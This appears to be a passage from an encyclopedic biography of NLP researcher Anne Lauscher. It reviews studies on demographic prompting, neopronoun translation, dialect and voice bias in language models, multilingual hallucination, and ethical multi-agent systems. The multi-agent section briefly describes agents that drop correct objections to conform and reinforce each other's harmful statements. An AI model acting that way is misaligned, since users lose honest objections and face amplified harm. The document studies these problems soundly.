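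Hung and colleagues concluded that the gains did not come from demographic knowledge. However, in their statistical analysis of all the runs, adaptation to gender, but not to age, showed a general benefit. The numbers in the table are consistent with a small benefit, too small to be of much practical use. The same controls could well have changed the interpretation of some earlier studies, which often compared an adapted model only with the original.

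### Asking a model to answer as someone else

By 2023, researchers could try sociodemographic prompting, a much simpler method than retraining a model. A user asks a language model to answer as a person with certain traits would, such as a given age, gender and education. Some researchers had proposed using these simulated people in place of survey respondents, while others had found that the answers repeated stereotypes.

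Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, ran the largest test up to that time, with 17 models and seven English datasets. Lauscher and Gurevych were the other two authors, and the paper appeared at EACL in 2024. The tasks were ones on which people disagree, such as how toxic a comment is. One of the comments complains that the welfare state breeds "unskilled parasites". In paraphrase, the two prompts for it are:

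- **Without a profile:** How toxic is this text? Choose from five levels, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".
- **With a profile:** How would a white, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree rate the toxicity of this text? Choose from the same five levels.

For two datasets, the profiles described the people who had rated the texts, and the team reused profiles from one of these for the other five datasets. The team used five profiles for each text and took the majority answer. The table shows the percentage of answers from the two best models overall that matched the dataset's accepted label.

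| Dataset | InstructGPT without profile | InstructGPT with profiles | OPT-IML without profile | OPT-IML with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, online forums | 48 | 51 | 50 | 55 |
| Toxicity, comments on news | 76 | 79 | 58 | 64 |
| Hate speech, Gab | 89 | 89 | 80 | 85 |
| Hate speech, Twitter | 87 | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| Stance, Twitter | 53 | 52 | 67 | 65 |
| Stance, news on global warming | 72 | 69 | 57 | 52 |
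| Sentiment | 36 | 39 | 27 | 35 |

Profiles helped both models with toxicity and sentiment but made them worse at stance detection, working out whether a writer is for or against something. This makes some sense, since the offensiveness of a comment depends more on who is reading than the writer's position does.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the profiles, though, because a majority of five answers is often more reliable than a single answer, whatever the prompts contain. When the team tried to predict one person's rating from that person's own profile, without a vote, the same two models gained only one to four points and were still wrong more than half the time. Across all the models, profiles had no significant overall effect on this task.

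Adding a profile changed many of the models' answers, up to 90% of them for a small model called Dolly on one dataset. But Dolly was close to random guessing on that dataset, and models whose answers changed more did not improve more. Adding a profile also never changed every model's answer on the same text.

The wording of the prompt affected the answers about as much as the profile did. Beck and colleagues kept the profiles the same but tried two other prompts, one that began with "Imagine you are a person of" and one that only listed the traits before the text. The first changed between 2% and 14% of InstructGPT's answers, depending on the dataset, and the second between 8% and 40%. For OPT-IML, the ranges were 8% to 35% and 10% to 95%. A researcher who sees different answers for a "liberal" and a "conservative" profile therefore needs to check that the difference remains when the prompt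 is reworded.

The technique was more promising for predicting where people would disagree. Flan-T5, which was poor at giving the right rating, was the best model at flagging texts on which human raters had differed, with an average F1 of 0.62. A project could use such a model to find texts that need more raters.

Later studies have mostly supported this caution. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) tested whether giving models a demographic profile brings their judgements of which texts are sexist closer to people's. Specifying an age group increased agreement with people of that age for GPT-4, Mistral and Qwen, but GPT-3.5 improved only for the group aged 46 and over. Specifying a gender did not reliably reduce gender bias, and the paper describes the effects of such instructions as inconsistent and unpredictable overall.

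Researchers who simulate surveys have used prompts that contain much more than the short profiles of 2023. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) used profiles that included political orientation and party sympathy as well as age, gender and education. The most consistently effective prompt was in English, included five worked examples and told the model to explain its reasoning. Good results with prompts like these would not show that age or gender alone is informative.

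Others have gone back to training. The method in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) first trains a hate-speech classifier on the text alone and freezes it. A small added network then learns to correct its output using facts about the rater. Each training example counts with the weight

(1 − ρ) + ρα,

where α is higher when the text alone leaves the classifier unsure, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that matters. If ρ is 0.8, an example with an α of 1 has full weight and one with an α of 0.1 has a weight of 0.28. The network therefore learns about raters mainly from texts that are hard to judge, which fits with what Beck and colleagues found: profiles tended to help on the datasets where raters disagreed most.

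### Pronouns

All these studies treated gender as binary, or nearly so, because their datasets did. When Trustpilot reviewers had not stated a gender, Hovy had inferred it from their first name if at least 95% of people with that name had the same gender. In her other main project in Milan, Lauscher questioned such assumptions.

In *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022), Lauscher, Hovy and Archie Crowley, a linguist at the University of South Carolina, surveyed the words that English speakers use in place of "he" and "she". Besides singular "they", the survey covers neopronouns, newly coined sets such as xe/xem/xyr. Some people use pronouns derived from a noun, a number or an emoji, some alternate between several sets, and some use none. The team searched 127 million lines from Reddit for unusual words ending in "-self" or "-selves". "Themself" appeared 24,697 times and "xemself"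 24 times. Most of the 9,075 different words appeared only once, and many were spelling mistakes or unrelated terms.

Grammars usually treat pronouns as a closed class, a short list that hardly changes. The paper argues that they now behave more like nouns, to which speakers add all the time, and sets out five requirements for language systems:

1. Do not infer a person's identity or pronouns, for example from the name John.
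2. Handle neopronouns as well as the established sets.
3. Handle pronouns that the system has never seen before.
4. Allow a person to use several sets or to change them.
5. Let users state their pronouns, where the system interacts with them.

An ordinary language model fails all five, according to the paper. Putting every unfamiliar pronoun into a class called "other" helps with new words but still relies on assumptions about people. The team preferred to replace all pronouns with a neutral placeholder during training, so that a model cannot learn that John is usually "he". A system can then add a person's actual pronouns during use.

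Replacing pronouns with placeholders could make it harder for a model to work out whom a sentence is about, since "he" and "she" help identify the person. The team therefore measured the effect on coreference resolution by replacing 98,677 pronouns in a standard dataset. The F1 score of a model trained on ordinary text dropped from 80.6 to 59.4 when it was tested on text with placeholders, but a model trained with them reached 76.4. That is a loss of about four points, which could be smaller in practice because the team also replaced words like "I" and "you", which don't indicate gender. They did not test the model on texts with real neopronouns, so the experiment gives better evidence of the method's effect on accuracy than of its benefit.

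Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) next tested commercial translation in *What about em?*. They wrote 164 English sentences with eight sets of pronouns and used Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL to translate them into Danish, Farsi (which DeepL did not offer), French, German and Italian. Native speakers then judged the roughly 2,300 translations.

Unfamiliar pronouns made the whole translated sentence worse. Compared with "he" and "she", the share of grammatical translations fell by up to 16 percentage points, depending on the type of pronoun. The share that kept the meaning fell by up to 13 points when judges ignored the pronoun and by up to 47 when they counted it. Even with "they", only half the Italian translations were grammatical. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became a sentence about an "Eir-Ring", treating "Eir" as a brand name.

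The engines translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time. They copied xe and ey unchanged in about 58% of cases and number pronouns in 74%, which may be what a person wants. Translating xe and ey was riskier, since 56% of the translations were gendered pronouns. From Danish into English, the engines turned the gender-neutral *hen* into "he" about 72% of the time and never into "they", although English has had singular "they" for centuries. That result comes from only 48 Danish sentences, a third of them with *hen*. All the figures describe the engines of 2022 or early 2023.

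The team also asked people affected by the problem what a good translation would be. In the main survey of 44 people, the most popular choice was a pronoun in the target language that matched the person's identity, but many preferred to avoid pronouns. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", German speakers suggested repeating the name, writing *die Person*, using the neopronoun *dey*, or rearranging the sentence to need no pronoun. The team therefore recommended letting users choose and, where that is impossible, translating without gender. A 2026 study, GRUFF, returned to German pronouns.

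Lauscher continued to work with the Milan group after moving to Hamburg. Their joint publications include a 2023 study of gender bias in translation by instruction-tuned models and another on knowledge of time and place in language models.

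## Professor at Hamburg: research and public views, 2022–2026

Lauscher's research group at the University of Hamburg started on 1 October 2022, according to the university's *Start of our research group* (2022). Her post was the first of three "open-topic" professorships under Germany's Excellence Strategy, a programme through which the federal and state governments fund selected universities.

Lauscher began as professor of Data Science in the business school and is now a full professor (W3, the highest grade in Germany) of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Informatics. The title seems to have changed between late October 2025 and January 2026. On 29 October, the University of Hamburg's *News (2025)* still listed Lauscher in the business school's Data Science department. A January job advertisement on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, uses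 the new title with the note "formerly Professorship of Data Science" (*Research Associate (Postdoc) in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Natural Language Processing)*). The chair had moved to informatics by 8 April 2026, when applications closed for another advertised post (University of Hamburg, *Research Associate for the Project Evaluating, Explaining, and Enabling Ethical Multi-Agent Systems*).

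Carolin Holtermann is first or joint first author of the group's studies of dialects, voices and images. Jae Hee Lee, also at Hamburg, works with Lauscher on groups of AI agents, and Urs Zaberer joined the Trustworthy AI Lab Hamburg as a doctoral student in February 2026. Lauscher also works regularly with Gurevych, with Glavaš, who is now at Würzburg, and with Minh Duc Bui and Katharina von der Wense in Mainz.

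The group also works with physicists. In one project listed in the Trustworthy AI Lab Hamburg's *Publications*, teams of language-model agents wrote code to search particle-physics data for anomalies, and their best solutions matched the best human results. Another project, which the university announced in March 2025, uses language models to help run the lasers at the European XFEL, an X-ray facility near Hamburg.

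### Bias against German dialects

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. Surveys have found that people tend to see dialect speakers as friendly but also as rural, temperamental or poorly educated. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce these stereotypes. They presented the study at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference.

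The team took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties: Low German, North Frisian, Saterland Frisian, Ripuarian (spoken around Cologne), Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. Many linguists would call the two Frisian varieties separate languages. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

Every prompt described two writers. The "naming" version identified one as writing in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic. The "usage" version showed the same passage in both varieties without naming them.

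In the association task, the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait such as "uneducated" and five for its opposite, and assigned each to one of the writers. The bias score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1.

Suppose the dialect writer gets four adjectives, three of which mean uneducated, and the other writer gets six, four of which mean educated. The score is 0.75 + 0.67 − 1, or 0.42. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the stereotype, 0 is no bias and −1 is a complete reversal.

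In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. In one scenario, two job seekers visit a career fair where one stall is hiring psychiatrists and the other farmworkers. Sending the dialect writer to the farm stall counted as +1 and the reverse as −1. The team averaged these values to get a score, so if 75 of 100 decisions fit the stereotype, the score is 0.5.

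Bui and colleagues tested ten models: a smaller and a larger version each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, the German model Leo-HessianAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. With six traits and two versions of the prompt, each task produced 120 scores. All but seven scores in the association task and all but three in the decision task differed significantly from zero. In the association task, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for "uneducated" when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when it showed the dialect. In the decision task, it scored 0.91 for the same trait when shown dialect texts.

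These scores measure how consistently a model chooses, not how strong its preference is. The model had to divide two roles between two writers, so even a slight preference could decide every case. In the association task, nine of the 14 significant results for friendliness linked the dialect writer to *unfriendly* words, whereas in the decision task the models' choices matched the human view that dialect speakers are friendly.

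To check whether models were reacting badly to any text that looks misspelled, the team distorted about half the words in the standard German passages. Except on friendliness, dialect texts produced more bias than distorted ones, though the difference was not significant for every model and trait. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task with dialect texts, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

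Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. In the decision task, the two versions differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced the higher score in 88% of those. In the association task, the figures were 44 of 60 and 70%. Earlier research on other groups had found the opposite. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann, a co-author of the dialect study, had shown that language models showed little open prejudice against African Americans but rated people harshly for writing in African American English.

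Bui and colleagues did not test why their result was different. One likely reason is that developers train models to avoid prejudiced answers about race and gender but, as the team points out, have largely overlooked dialect. Naming a dialect would then bring up the stereotype with little to suppress it. A label also identifies the dialect clearly, so the model does not have to recognise it from the text. In addition, the texts were encyclopedia articles, which are unlikely to suggest poor education. Comparing the same models before and after safety training could show how much the first explanation matters.

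German dialects are mostly spoken, so the written passages are an unusual form of them. The group's next large bias study used speech.

### Bias from the sound of a voice

Audio language models process speech directly instead of first converting it to text, so they also receive the speaker's pitch, accent and rhythm. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues tested whether these models judge men and women differently when both say the same thing.

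They used 1,370 recordings, 400 of them synthetic, in which male and female voices spoke the same everyday sentences. For each recording, a model chose which of two words better described the speaker. There were 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 pairs of jobs in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". The measure was the log odds ratio,

LOR = ln [ (M_m × F_f) / (F_m × M_f) ],

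where M and F count the choices for male and female voices, and the small letter shows whether the model chose the stereotypically male or female word. If a model picks the male word for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the result is ln [(60 × 55) / (45 × 40)], or about 0.61. Equal treatment gives 0.

The eight models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON-1, MERaLiON-2, Voxtral and Llama-Omni. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most biased, scoring 0.63 for jobs, close to the score in the invented example. GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 showed a small but significant bias, and MERaLiON-2, Voxtral and Llama-Omni showed none.

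A model may show no bias only because it cannot tell men's and women's voices apart. When asked for the speaker's gender, Gemini Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 53.5% and Llama-Omni 36%. Holtermann and colleagues criticise standard tests of audio models for rewarding gender recognition, since developers who aim for high scores may increase bias without intending to. GPT-4o Audio refused to state the speaker's gender, but its word choices still differed slightly depending on whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

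To compare voice with text, the team gave models a transcript that began with a typical man's or woman's name. The paper lists results for four models.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

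Voice produced more bias in the first three models, but for jobs GPT-4o Audio showed more than four times as much bias with text as with voice. The paper's statement that text-based safeguards "catastrophically fail" with voice input is therefore too strong. The paper also compares a voice with a first name, and a model may respond more strongly to one of these signals for reasons unrelated to audio itself.

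Gemini Pro's free-form writing showed similar stereotypes. In its short profiles of two speakers who had said the same thing, the odds of the word "authoritative" were almost ten times as high for men, and the odds of "collaborative" were more than five times as high for women.

Holtermann and colleagues then sorted the recordings by pitch into eight groups, from the lowest voices (84 to 104 Hz) to the highest (208 to 515 Hz). Gemini Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 49.9% of the lowest group and 68.2% of the highest. Most low voices belong to men, so this difference could reflect gender rather than pitch. To test this, the team used software to lower the highest voices step by step, and all eight models gradually chose female adjectives less often. Gemini Pro's rate fell to 47.1%, compared with 46.6% for naturally low voices.

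The gradual fall is good evidence that pitch itself affects the answers. The near-perfect match at the end is weaker evidence, because the team reported whichever step came closest to the low voices. Lowering the pitch would give women the answers men get, but the models' answers would still depend on the speaker's voice. The team has not yet tested how lowering the pitch affects the models' general performance.

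The study also included a survey of 1,000 people in the United States. Of these, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity from their voice. Strong objections were more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%). Voice could therefore deter some of the people it would help most, at least if companies tell them about the inference. The survey measured stated intentions and recruited only people who already take part in online studies.

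Holtermann and colleagues chose models that were current in November 2025. Both Gemini versions date from June 2025, so the scores do not show how newer voice models behave.

### Images and errors across languages

Changing the language of a prompt can also change the result. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) studied this in image generators. Native speakers translated prompts such as "A photo of a German person" from English into 13 other languages. The team tested seven models on these prompts, which covered 171 cultural identities.

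If a Finnish prompt asks for a German person, the picture should look the same as one from an English prompt. To measure whether it does, the team turned each image into a list of numbers and computed

SoS = cos(image, average image for the culture) − cos(image, average image for the language).

If a picture's similarity is 0.70 to the average image of Germans and 0.75 to the average image from Finnish prompts, its score is −0.05. A negative score means that the language influenced the picture more than the request did. The average score was negative for six of the seven models and lowest for Stable Diffusion XL, at −0.048. AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, averaged +0.05.

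Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the pictures it made from Finnish prompts, often in a snowy forest. Blood appeared in the descriptions of almost a quarter of the pictures Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts.

Six models showed what the team calls a strong tendency in at least two languages. "Strong" means that the median score was in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations had to qualify, and the label does not show how bad they are. Poor understanding of the prompt probably explains much of the effect, since the developers of four of the models did not advertise them as multilingual. Even AltDiffusion followed the language more than the request in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, on which it was not explicitly trained.

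In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) estimated how often language models make things up in 30 languages. They asked 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters a total of 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles. A detector, itself a language model, compared the answers with the articles and marked unsupported tokens (words or parts of words).

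The detector makes mistakes, so the team corrected its count:

rate = (P × H) / (R × N),

where H is the number of tokens it flagged, N the number of tokens in the answers, P the share of its flags that are correct, and R the share of real errors that it finds. If it flags 600 of 10,000 tokens, with P at 0.8 and R at 0.6, the estimate is 800 tokens, or 8%.

Each model's average hallucination rate across the languages was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of online text in the language. Smaller models hallucinated more overall, and so did models that supported more languages, although the second finding is based on only a few model families.

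The correction strongly affects the ranking. In Hebrew, the detector found only 33% of the errors in the team's test data, so the formula multiplied its count by about 2.5. Before correction, the detector had flagged roughly 7% of the Hebrew tokens and 5% of the Sindhi ones. The team took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, so the questions were not equally difficult across languages. The lack of a correlation is interesting, but the differences between individual languages are uncertain.

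### Groups of AI agents

All these studies test one model at a time. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue that this is not enough when models work together as agents, because models that behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. Their examples include groupthink, in which agents drop correct objections to conform, and toxic agreement, in which agents repeat and reinforce each other's harmful statements.

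The paper sets out a research plan based on mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the parts of a network's internal calculations that cause a given output. In an imagined case, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group from a forum and agree to do so. Researchers trace the agreement to an attention head (a component that passes information between words) that is copying harmful words from the other agent. They weaken that signal while the model runs and, if this works, retrain only the part responsible.

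Lee and colleagues expect such repairs to be more reliable than instructions in a prompt, which a model may ignore. But they report no experiments and acknowledge that the analysis would need a lot of computing power for large groups. Researchers would also need access to the models' internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

The plan became E4-MALM, a project in a German Research Foundation (DFG) programme. The DFG set up the programme for six years (*Priority Programme "Robust Assessment & Safe Applicability of Language Modelling"*, 2025). The University of Hamburg advertised a doctoral position in the project from 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2029, "pending approval of external funding". The University of Tübingen's *Koordinationsfonds* lists the same dates for the programme's coordination project. E4-MALM therefore probably began on time, but the matching dates do not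 confirm that it did.

### Public views

In a September 2022 welcome interview, *We need effective, inclusive, fair, and sustainable AI technologies*, Lauscher (2022) said that AI should work well and meet ethical standards. She asked whether chatbots could moderate political debates so that a range of views is heard. She said that such systems should not simply repeat "hegemonic and conservative viewpoints", and that even a fair and useful system could harm the climate through its energy use.

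ChatGPT appeared two months later. In March 2023 Paul Sutter interviewed Lauscher about what the new systems meant for science and the challenges they posed, under the title *KI wird unsere Gesellschaft transformieren* ("AI will transform our society"). The University of Hamburg's *Coverage in the Media* also lists a March 2025 podcast on becoming a professor and a joint interview with Holtermann that August on fairer AI images. In November 2025 the German news site tagesschau.de covered the dialect study.

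In May 2026, Lauscher presented the dialect and voice research to readers of the newspaper *Hamburger Abendblatt* in *To what extent does artificial intelligence discriminate?* She welcomed voice systems because they open AI to people who have difficulty reading and writing, but warned that these people often have less digital experience and are more exposed to bias. She also wrote that her group's work shows fair systems are possible with the right data and consistent testing. The dialect and voice studies don't directly support that claim, since neither tested a way of training a fairer model. The group's earlier work on debiasing is better evidence, though its results were mixed.

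In the same article, Lauscher wrote that a question in English leads to significantly less incorrect output than one in Korean, but she gave no figures or source. The 30-language study cannot confirm this, because it included Korean but not English. It also measured the share of tokens in an answer that the reference article does not support, whereas Lauscher may have meant the share of questions that a model gets wrong. These measures can differ greatly. For example, if a model is asked for a date and writes a long paragraph in which only the date is wrong, it has failed the question but has a low hallucination rate.

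The claim is plausible if it refers to wrong answers. In Lauscher's 2020 experiments on transfer between languages, models did worse in every other language than in English. But ul Islam and colleagues did not find that languages with less online text generally have higher hallucination rates, so applying the claim to hallucination rates would require a direct test.

The Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced a talk by Lauscher for 28 July 2026 on the visibility of LGBTIQ+ people in generative AI. According to the summary in TUHH's *Veranstaltungen*, AI systems may leave identities out, or show them inaccurately or as stereotypes, and even accurate representation can create new risks for the people it makes visible. The mistranslated neopronouns that Lauscher studied earlier are examples of inaccurate representation.

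In their paper, Lauscher, Lee and Albrecht warn that groups of agents could develop unpredictable harmful strategies without "proper assessment and governance". This is the closest remark in these sources to a discussion of catastrophic AI risk or regulation, neither of which comes up in the 2022 interview or the 2026 article.
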